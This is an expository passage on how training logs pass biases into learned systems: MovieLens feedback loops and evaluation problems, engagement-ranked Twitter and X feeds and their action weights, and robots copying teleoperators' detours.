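Researchers test film recommenders much as they test planners on nuScenes, by hiding part of a log, such as the last film each person rated, and scoring a model on how well it predicts the hidden part. The best-known log comes from MovieLens, a free website where people rate films and receive suggestions for others. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, has run the site since 1997 and releases the ratings from time to time. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024. Film datasets made up about a quarter of all dataset uses, more than datasets on any other subject, and the version with a million MovieLens ratings appeared across a wide range of research topics.

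MovieLens users decide what score to give a film, but the site's own recommender influences which films they see and therefore rate. A model that predicts the rating log well may have learned what viewers like, or what an older recommender showed them.

### How a film comes to be rated

MovieLens can't personalise recommendations for someone who has rated nothing, so it first collects some preferences. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) traces how this process changed. Early versions of the site asked for at least five ratings and showed ten films per page, nine of them random and one from a hand-made list of recognisable titles. From February 2003, the site asked for 15 ratings and picked films for their popularity, leaving out some of the most popular. This sign-up process took newcomers 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of them didn't finish.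 In version 4, launched in November 2014, newcomers distribute points among groups of films.

After that, the site mainly shows films that it expects the user to rate highly. Version 4 orders them by

score = 0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

where both ranks run from 0 to 1. Each new rating changes the predictions, and with them the next page. Users can also search for films themselves, but Gilbert and colleagues think this is unlikely to remove the site's influence on what they rate.

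### What happens when researchers remove or shuffle ratings

*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) audited the ratings of 24,812 people who used the site only between 2015 and 2018 and rated at least 35 films. Nearly half (49.19%) gave all their ratings in a single day, and 85.6% finished within five days. They averaged 170 ratings each, so they can't have rated the films in the order they watched them.

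People rated a wider range of films as they continued. Among 3,599 heavier users in the 2018 data, the first 15 ratings covered 3,690 different films, while ratings 76 to 90 covered 5,250. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the site, which they say drew a newcomer's first 15 films from a small pool of mostly famous titles. Gilbert and colleagues contradict part of this account in their history, where they report that version 4 dropped the 15-rating minimum. The range widened either way, but the boundary at 15 may be less sharp than Fan and colleagues assume.

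The researchers then trained seven recommenders to predict the last film each person rated. They removed either the first 15, the last 15 or a random 15 of each person's ratings from the training data. Accuracy generally fell in each case. Removing the last 15 reduced accuracy more than removing the first 15 for every method except the simplest, which recommends the most-rated films to everyone. That method depended more on the early ratings because they are concentrated on well-known films.

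Fan and colleagues suggest that a person's last few ratings help predict the hidden film because the site had personalised its pages by then, so those ratings and the hidden film came from similar lists. In most logs, recent behaviour is informative because people's tastes and circumstances change, but that is a weak explanation here because half the people finished within a day.

In a second experiment, they shuffled the order of each person's training ratings and left the hidden film alone. They retrained three models that use the order of ratings and measured how often the hidden film was among a model's top ten suggestions:

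| Model | Original order | Shuffled order | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 10.3% | 6.0% | 42% |
| TiSASRec | 13.8% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Caser | 7.1% | 3.4% | 52% |

This is close to the third kind of evidence for an inherited trait, since changing the data changed what the models could do. But shuffling destroys all order in the ratings, including order that users created, for example by rating a film and then looking up its sequel. The released data also don't record which films were on each page, so Fan and colleagues had to use the films people rated as a stand-in. The experiment shows that much of the models' accuracy depends on the rating order. The site probably produced a good deal of that order, but the experiment can't show how much.

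Fan and colleagues conclude that it is not a good idea to evaluate recommenders on MovieLens, though they still consider it useful for checking that a program reproduces published results. Part of their objection would remain even if the site had shown films at random, because rating a film from memory takes almost no time or effort, whereas someone choosing a film for the evening has to spend time and perhaps money on it.

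### Two equally liked films

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, define the terms for these problems, which researchers often use inconsistently. Exposure bias arises because people can react only to items they have come across, so a missing reaction doesn't mean dislike. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to concentrate on items that are already popular. Ratings are missing not at random when the chance that a rating is missing depends on the person, the item or the rating itself. As evidence, Chen and colleagues describe a survey that compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had picked themselves. When people chose what to rate, they mostly rated things they liked, and they were more likely to rate something particularly good or bad.

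An invented example shows how exposure can perpetuate itself. A site has room for one film on its front page. It shows film A to 9,000 visitors and film B to 1,000. The films are equally appealing, and 20% of visitors click on whichever one they see, so film A gets 1,800 clicks and film B gets 200. A model that learns to reproduce the clicks gives A a probability of 90%. If the site then shows the films in those proportions, the next round of clicks will have the same 9 to 1 ratio. If it always shows the film with more clicks, B will no longer appear on the front page.

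Training on clicks is a form of conditioning on success, in which a film's base rate is how often the site showed it. If B were the better film and 30% of visitors clicked on it, its odds would grow by a factor of 1.5 in each round of retraining, and it would take six rounds to overtake A. (All this takes clicks as evidence of what people want, which is a separate question.)

The usual correction, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the site showed that film. Film A's clicks then count as 1,800/0.9 = 2,000, and B's as 200/0.1 = 2,000. Each total estimates how many clicks the film would have had if the site had shown it to all 10,000 visitors.

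The same idea works for predicted ratings. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, give the standard formula:

estimated average error = (1/NM) × Σ error(u,i) / P(u,i)

There are N users and M films, and the sum covers only the ratings in the data. P(u,i) is the probability that user u's rating of film i is among them. If these probabilities are correct and none is zero, the estimate is right on average for all user-film pairs, including those with no rating.

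The correction can't help a film the site never showed, because there are no clicks to weight, and it is unreliable for films the site rarely showed. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 visitors saw B. B would get two clicks on average, each counted as 1,000. About one time in ten, it would get no clicks and look worthless, while four clicks would make it look twice as good as A. Engineers often cap the weights to limit these swings. With a cap of 100, B's two clicks would count as only 200, against about 2,000 for A, so most of the old imbalance would return.

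Often nobody outside the company knows the probabilities. If researchers believed the site had shown B 20% of the time instead of 10%, they would calculate 1,000 clicks for B and 2,250 for A. Using each film's share of the clicks to estimate its exposure is even worse, because every film then gets the same corrected total no matter how much people like it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *DPR* that a similar practice, estimating exposure from an item's number of interactions, ignores how earlier rounds of recommendation produced those interactions.

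### Whose ratings they are

Researchers have long used the 1M version more than any other. It contains 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 people, of whom 4,331 (72%) are men. The men rated an average of 174 films each and the women 144, so men gave 753,769 ratings, or 75% of the total. When every rating counts equally in training, a model's overall accuracy therefore depends more on how well it predicts men's ratings than women's.

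GroupLens also excludes anyone with fewer than 20 ratings from most versions of the dataset. *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* (Beel and Brunel, 2019) estimated the effect from an unfiltered version and found that these people are 42% of users but contribute only 5% of ratings. Six standard algorithms had an average error of 1.03 stars for this group, compared with 0.84 for everyone else. The ranking of the algorithms didn't change, so the exclusion probably does little harm to comparisons between them, but it makes them all seem more accurate than they would be for a new user.

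Joseph Konstan, a co-founder of MovieLens, gave Beel and Brunel two reasons for the rule. Researchers need enough ratings per person to train and test on, and the first ratings reflect whatever procedure the site used for newcomers. The rule only partly solves the second problem, because it removes people who stopped early but keeps the early ratings of everyone who continued.

### Twenty rounds of retraining

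In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated what happens when a recommender trains repeatedly on reactions to its own suggestions. They started with the MovieLens 1M ratings and ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. In each round, the algorithm trained on the current data and gave every user a list of films. Simulated users were more likely to select films near the top of the list. The simulation calculated a rating for each selected film from the user's and the film's average ratings, plus some random noise, and added it to the data for the next round.

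The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds with all three algorithms. It rose most steeply with BPR, which learns from which films people rated and ignores the scores. BPR also recommended a fairly wide range of films at first, but that range clearly narrowed.

Mansoury and colleagues explain the rise with a short calculation. If the recommended films are on average more popular than the films already in the data by an amount θ, adding K new ratings to a dataset of size D raises its average popularity by

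θ × K / (D + K)

The next model trains on these data, which lean further towards popular films, and recommends films that are even more popular. The argument depends on θ being positive, so it would not apply to a recommender that deliberately favoured obscure films.

The simulation also tracked the mix of genres in each person's history. Women's histories moved further from their starting point than men's, and the difference between the two groups shrank. Women's genre mix approached that of the original user population, which was mostly male, while men's moved slightly away from it. The researchers stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

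This result is suggestive, but the simulated users chose films by their position on the list. They couldn't reject a highly placed film that didn't appeal to them, and they never found films elsewhere. Women also started with shorter histories, so adding the same number of films would change their genre mix more, even if the recommendations suited both groups equally well. Repeating the simulation with equal numbers of men and women and histories of equal length would show how much of the difference comes from men's larger share of the data.

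### Measuring the old recommender's share

Researchers can estimate how much a recommender has shaped a log by comparing ratings from before and after its recommendations began. Pan and colleagues did this with MovieLens data from 2005 to 2011, when new users had to rate 15 films before getting personalised recommendations. Average scores were relatively low for the first 15 ratings, jumped at the 16th and then gradually declined. Because the jump comes exactly when recommendations start, it is some of the most direct evidence that the site changed what people rated. The later decline is consistent with a recommender that shows the films with the highest predicted ratings first.

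They also used the first 15 ratings as a test set for inverse-propensity weighting. A neural network estimated the probability that each user would rate each film next, and a second model trained on the reweighted 16th to 45th ratings. The mean squared error was 1.7% to 3.4% lower than without weights in three overlapping periods. These gains are small, and in some periods no larger than the variation between runs. On ratings from the book site Goodreads, the error was 1.9% lower in one period and 0.4% lower in the other two. The researchers attribute the small gains to the large swings that small probabilities cause, which were severe in both datasets even though they capped the weights. The recommendations became somewhat more varied.

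The test set has a weakness too. Pan and colleagues describe the first 15 films as random, but according to Gilbert and colleagues, the site was choosing them for popularity in those years. Konstan recalls a mixture of popularity and entropy, a measure of how varied a film's ratings are. The site's choices therefore influenced even early ratings, although the user's own previous ratings did not. The first five ratings in the 1M data might be a better baseline, since most of those users joined when nine of every ten films on a newcomer's page were random. Even then, people could rate only films they had seen.

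Random exposure avoids more of these problems. Xu and colleagues used Coat, a dataset that contains both ordinary ratings and questionnaire ratings of randomly assigned items. Positive reactions were spread almost evenly across items in the random data and much less evenly in the ordinary data. Adding some of the random data to the training set improved recommendations at first. Beyond a certain proportion, it made them worse, although the average popularity of the recommended items kept falling.

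Xu and colleagues conclude that the old exposure pattern isn't entirely harmful. A shop displays this season's fashions partly because people want them, and a model trained only on random displays would lose that information. If this is right, removing every trace of the previous recommender is the wrong goal. Developers would need to decide which traces to keep, and they couldn't do so from popularity alone, because an item can be popular because it is good, because it was shown often, or both.

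*Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) uses pooled recommendations instead of random exposure. The researchers recruited MovieLens users, produced 22 sets of recommendations with diverse algorithms, pooled the results and asked the users which of the films they would be interested in watching. No single recommender determines which films people see, but a film that none of the algorithms suggests still goes unjudged. When the researchers ranked the methods by hidden ratings, recommending the most-rated films came in the middle of the 22, but its position changed when they ranked the methods by users' interest in watching the films.

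MovieLens is still a standard dataset, despite the audits. Beel and Brunel found it in 40% of the papers that used existing datasets at the field's main conference in 2017 and 2018. According to *FINALLY* (2026), 20 of the 58 full papers at the 2024 conference used it, slightly fewer than the 22 that used Amazon reviews. Evidence for the last two years is less systematic but also suggests that MovieLens is widely used. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that papers on reproducibility rely heavily on MovieLens, Amazon and the music dataset LastFM. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) chose MovieLens for its experiments partly because earlier reviews had found it in 40% to 84% of papers. Only eight of the 58 papers from 2024 explained why their datasets suited the experiment.

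## Social media feeds trained on what people click

A MovieLens rating is at least an opinion, because the person chose a number of stars to describe a film. Social media companies mostly have weaker evidence, such as logs showing that someone liked a post, shared it, replied to it or stayed on it for half a minute. They train models to predict these reactions, then show users more of what they are likely to react to. The users are the demonstrators, but unlike a self-driving car, the system doesn't act in their place. Whether it serves them depends on how well their reactions reflect what they want.

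### Two selves and one log

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

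Their model divides each user into two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self will stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They assume that the people running the platform want to satisfy those preferences but can observe only how long users stay.

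Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and q the chance after each item that it remains interested. Let p be the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness. W is what the user could gain by spending the time elsewhere. For a user who visits,

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

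The first term in each formula covers the items viewed while the reflective self is interested. The second covers the items viewed after it loses interest, each of which brings no benefit and subtracts W.

In the paper's main example, the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, values chosen here for illustration, the averages are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Items viewed after the reflective self has had enough | Net benefit |
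|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would do the user more harm than good, so the user stays away. A company that measured only session length would see that number improve steadily until the user suddenly left. It also couldn't use average session length to distinguish moreish content from good content. With p at 0 and q raised to 8/9, sessions would again average nine items, but the net benefit would be 18 instead of 6.

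The log therefore mixes the choices of two demonstrators who share one account, and it doesn't record who made each choice. When p is 0.9, nearly two thirds of the recorded views happen after the reflective self has lost interest, so a model trained to predict what this user will view next learns mostly from those views.

Moreishness isn't always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If value (v) rose from 3 to 4 as moreishness (p) rose from 0 to 1, the user's benefit would grow until p reached about 0.55, then shrink while sessions kept getting longer. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when no impulse is involved, for example if a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. However, the researchers prove that maximising engagement is close to ideal if no content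 is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model can't show which kind of content a real platform has, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they may have enough to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also leave people more satisfied.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made a similar comparison from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts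 that person followed.

Participants then judged the tweets from both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side and how the tweet made them feel about that side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter.

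The differences below are in standard deviations, based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
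| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile tweets than people would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers had expected readers of the ranked tweets to be happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds partly on whether users come back. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, and also slightly more happiness. Overall they liked the ranked tweets a little better, but liked the political ones less.

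Probably no one at Twitter chose to promote anger. In April 2023 the algorithm relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and watching a video. The anger probably came from the log of users' behaviour. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that emotional language had a much weaker effect. Together, the audit and this study provide the first two kinds of evidence for an inherited trait. The third would require retraining the algorithm on different reactions, which the researchers couldn't do.

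The audit also measured reactions immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political polarisation after two weeks to three months. Those experiments couldn't show whether, over a longer time, people write angrier posts because they learn that such posts spread. The audit's participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% against 43%).

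### A feed ranked by what people say they want

The researchers then built a third feed from the same answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want them. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

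Asking people what they wanted made the feed more pleasant, but possibly also more one-sided. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed also cut hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from those after reading Twitter's ranked feed.

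Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly a considered one, which ranking by survey answers would reproduce rather than correct.

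Part of the problem may be the small pool of tweets. Engagement-based algorithms had chosen about half of it, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. But the researchers chose this rule, and participants hadn't asked for it.

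### What X's model learns and what the company sets

X published code for its "For You" feed in 2026, which makes it possible to separate the predictions from the company's decisions. As X (2026) describes the version released in May, a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, reads a user's recent likes, replies, shares and other reactions. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 listed actions, including liking, replying, following the author, lingering and reporting the post. The feed then ranks posts by

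score = Σ weight of action × predicted probability of action

The probabilities come from the log, but the company sets the weights. X added its working weights to the published code on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Social Media Today gives these values, from an analysis by a Business Insider reporter:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
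| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights may change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after an earlier release, notes that platforms tend to adjust such weights often.

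*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a code walkthrough that its author prepared with AI help, explains that the weights multiply the chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, even though its weight is 468 times as large (234 versus 0.5). Rare actions need large weights to have any noticeable effect on the score.

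A hypothetical example shows how the weights can change which post ranks higher. A user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking a political provocation and a 4% chance of replying. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the provocation scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, so the provocation ranks higher. If X gave replies the same weight as likes, the same log and model predictions would produce scores of 0.055 for the photo and 0.03 for the provocation, and the photo would rank higher.

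The negative weights can also reverse the order. If the user also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the provocation, its score would fall by 0.234 to just below zero. But this helps only with posts people are inclined to report. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, may reply every time and never report anything.

X's feed still reflects many deliberate choices, although X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics from the system. That claim describes only how the model scores relevance. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps about 44%. When two people follow each other, the weight on replying to one another's original posts rises from 5 to 20. The code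 can also lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. Separate filters remove spam, violence and posts by blocked accounts.

Some effects are harder to attribute to either the log or the company. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* argues that posts with outside links score lower because a reader who follows the link leaves X and can't like the post. If so, the model has learned from a gap in the log, which contains no like even when the reader was grateful for the link, and X would not need a rule against links to produce the effect. The argument is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and it predates the published weights. X could test it by comparing the model's predictions for the same posts with and without their links.

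The amount of anger in the feed probably also depends on both user behavior and the company's weights. If hostile posts attract replies, the model learns this from users. The reply weight then determines how much this pattern affects the feed, and X can change that weight without retraining the model. X therefore chooses how much to reward the reactions that hostility provokes, even though it may not have chosen to promote hostility.

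### Asking for users who come back

Some researchers have tried to replace immediate reactions with a longer-term target, retention, which means that users keep returning to the service. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (2024) does this with Decision Transformer, the return-conditioned method described earlier. Engineers specify a level of future reward, and the model outputs an item to match.

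This is conditioning with a business measure, retention, as the label. It selects among recommendations already in the log, favouring those that preceded high retention, regardless of why people returned. Like conditioning on safe arrivals in the stop-sign log, it changes little when the options have similar effects on the label.

Suppose political arguments fill 20% of the places in a logged feed, and users return the next day after seeing 81% of the arguments and 80% of the other posts. Conditioning on a return raises the share of arguments only to 20.2%. Such small changes are probably common, because a single post seldom decides whether somebody comes back. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) cites researchers who make the related point that retention builds up over many interactions, which makes it hard to credit to particular items or sequences.

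Retention also depends on who the users are. Asking for retention gives more weight to habitual users, just as asking for punctual trips gave more weight to the faster drivers. A model that can't tell habitual users from casual ones would shift towards whatever the old recommender showed the habitual users, even if those recommendations had no effect on whether they returned. A model with each user's history can avoid some of this error.

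Under the two-selves model, retention is better evidence than session length because the reflective self decides whether to return. But retention doesn't show how much a visit helped. In the table above, the user comes back whether the net benefit is 10 or 1, so a recommender conditioned on returning would have no basis for ranking the first above the second. Adding more targets doesn't remove this limitation unless one of them measures benefit. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (2025) notes that earlier retention methods handled a single objective, and proposes letting engineers change the combination of objectives while the system is running, though they would still have to decide which objectives to include.

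### Whether behaviour is better evidence than words

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because survey answers may fail to predict behaviour and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. For example, someone can say they want fewer political quarrels and then read them every evening. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A defender of the ranked feed could take this as better evidence of what people want than what they say in surveys.

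The audit partly supports that defence. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the reactions in Twitter's log carry some information about what people want. The defence is weaker for political tweets, where the preference was reversed. Time spent can't settle the disagreement, because good content and content that is hard to stop consuming both lengthen sessions.

Embarrassment about enjoying hostile tweets is unlikely to fully explain the answers. Participants also favoured removing the other side's tweets and keeping hostility towards that side, which isn't an obvious way to appear fair-minded. The audit can't show that people would be better off with the feed they asked for, since nobody used it for long.

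A later study suggests that which behaviour a feed learns from matters more than whether it learns from behaviour or from what people say. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts.

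Some behaviour agreed fairly well with what people said they valued, including following accounts, liking posts (correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans) and reposting them (0.41 and 0.28). Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Epstein and colleagues note that X's earlier code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that Democrats in particular may reply to posts they object to and then be shown more of them, in a loop like those in the MovieLens simulations.

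The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 recorded reactions from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. They say the explanation needs a causal test. X could run one by lowering the reply weight for a random group of users while leaving the model unchanged. If the promoted posts then matched those users' values better, the company's weighting was part of the cause. Any remaining mismatch could come from the other weights or from what the model had learned from the log. Retraining the model without argumentative replies would help distinguish between these causes.

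## Robots that repeat their operators' detours

Social media companies train on reactions that people leave while doing something else, but much robot data comes from people whose job is to demonstrate tasks. An operator steers a robot through a task, such as moving a block, and engineers train a policy on the recording. Nobody involved wants the robot to take a roundabout route, but *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), by the Maniformer team, shows that robots can learn such routes.

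The team's records cover 207,030 hours of data collection and about 20,000 tasks. The team used them mainly to estimate how many tasks need particular kinds of control. The training experiments were far smaller, and the one on detours used 100 demonstrations per model.

### How poor equipment gets into the recording

In teleoperation, the operator moves a controller, the robot follows, a camera sends back a picture, and the operator adjusts. If the parts of the robot that a task needs all move at once, the delay around this loop is

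total delay = sending the command + processing it + response of the slowest part + video

When the video feed lags, the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the feed to catch up and then moves back. The robot may still grasp the object, but the recording contains a pause and a correction that grasping the object didn't require.

The team measured how much delay slowed a simulated reaching task, with ten trials per condition. For a 2 cm target, adding 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, and adding 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. The source of a delay can be hard to spot. Some filters that smooth the operator's commands take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute, yet make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds.

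Awkward controls also slow operators down. If one hand controller operates the base, waist, head and arms in turn, the operator has to keep stopping to switch. The team moved control of the base and head to a headset and had software determine the waist's movement. This cut the median time for picking an item off the floor and placing it on a table behind the robot from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds. Stiff control makes it harder to handle contact with objects. A robot that rigidly holds its commanded position pushes against a door's hinge, so the operator has to keep correcting it. Operators opened the door in 83% of trials with stiff control and in all trials with control that yields to force.

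Limited reach is a subtler problem, because an arm may reach a spot but be unable to hold a tool there at the right angle. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, humanoid arms could reach 55% of positions at best, but covered only 41% of the tool directions tested. Table-mounted arms reached 91% of positions and covered 75% of directions. An operator working near these limits has to shift the robot's body or take an indirect path.

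These experiments show that poor equipment makes demonstrations slower or less reliable. They don't measure how many detours each fault adds to the recordings, so the first step of the argument, that poor equipment causes detours, depends partly on the team's account of what operators do.

### Training on detours

The team tested the second link directly with a task in which a robot's right arm picks up a block and puts it down, and then its left arm does the same. They fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that works from camera images and joint positions, on four sets of 100 demonstrations, in which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% were trajectories with pauses and detours. On average, these trajectories had a 33% longer wrist path than the clean ones, about 1.8 times the joint jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and 1.6 pauses longer than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones.

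| Share of detour demonstrations | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path, trained robot (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk, trained robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Robot's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

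From the first column to the last, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 0.215 metres and the robot's path by 0.194 metres. The robot reproduced about 90% of the added distance, but only about 45% of the added jerk. It also took 29% longer. Its wrist moved at about the same speed, so the extra time came from longer paths and more waiting.

The robot's path lengthened by roughly as much as the average demonstration, as the mixture formula predicts for a policy that reproduces all its demonstrators. A policy that followed the majority would have ignored the detours at 20% and taken them in full at 80%, adding about 0.27 metres. The averages don't distinguish between a full detour on some runs and a moderate one on every run. The operators' detours also don't account for all of the robot's wandering, because even with clean data its path was 0.11 metres longer than the demonstrations,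 and the gap was about the same in every column.

The robot didn't copy pauses as directly. Its number of long pauses showed no consistent trend, but it changed speed and direction more often. π0.5 plans a short batch of actions at a time, and the jump in velocity from one batch to the next grew from 36% to 58% when only a fifth of the demonstrations contained detours. The team conjectures that pauses and corrections lead to more varied actions in the same situation, so successive plans don't match.

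Roughness varies between recordings, which is probably part of the reason that copying removes it but keeps the route. If an operator's hand jerks left at some point in one demonstration and right in another, the two movements tend to cancel out in a model trained on both, but detours that swing the same way don't. Also, once the robot has started on a detour, it is in a place that appears only in the detour recordings, and in those recordings the operator continues the detour.

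Jerk comes mostly from tiny, fast movements. Suppose a hand swings smoothly 10 centimetres out and back over two seconds while wobbling by 1 millimetre five times a second. The wobble has 10 times the peak jerk of the swing, although the swing is 100 times as large. A slightly imprecise model can therefore lose most of the jerk and still reproduce the swing almost perfectly.

This experiment provides all three kinds of evidence for an inherited trait, but it covers only one task and one model. The team acknowledges that some of its experiments used a single training run, and it reports no margins of error for these averages. The difference between 0% and 20% could be chance, but the steady rise in path length across all four sets is harder to attribute to chance.

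### Knowledge the recording lacks

A recording can also mislead by leaving something out. In another of the team's experiments, a block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. The team compared three ways of demonstrating this, with 30 trials each:

| What the operator did | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
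| Watched through the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the operator knew where the block was and the recording didn't show it until after the choice. Suppose the block was on the left in half of the demonstrations. The opening image looked the same either way, and the operator used the left arm half the time, so even a perfect imitator could only guess. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. (This is the reverse of causal confusion, where a recording contains a misleading clue.)

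The second case shows that giving the operator the robot's view isn't enough if the operator already knows the answer. In the third case, the robot learned to look as well as to reach. Looking first seems to have helped only with the choice of arm. If trials with the wrong arm were counted as failures, the robot succeeded in 67%, 75% and 60% of the trials in which it chose correctly, so looking first didn't make it better at handling the block.

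This result shows that some detours are useful. Leaning over to look makes a demonstration longer and less direct, so keeping only the shortest recordings would discard the movement that made the correct choice possible. The team recommends keeping movements that gather information and removing those that only compensate for the equipment. Telling them apart requires knowing why the operator moved.

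Some equipment errors do less damage. The team added false offsets to the recorded joint angles, as if the demonstrations came from badly calibrated robots. With a quarter of the data left clean, success in the most precise part of a test-tube task was 66.7%, about the same as with entirely clean data (63.3%). When offset data replaced the clean quarter, success fell to 26.7%. The robot that runs the trained model still has to be calibrated, because a miscalibrated one failed in all 30 trials.

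### Differences between operators and devices

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded six people of varying skill, each of whom gave 50 demonstrations per task. The resulting dataset is part of robomimic, a common robotics benchmark. The researchers sorted the operators into three pairs and trained models on different combinations. In one simulated task, the robot had to place a square nut on a rod:

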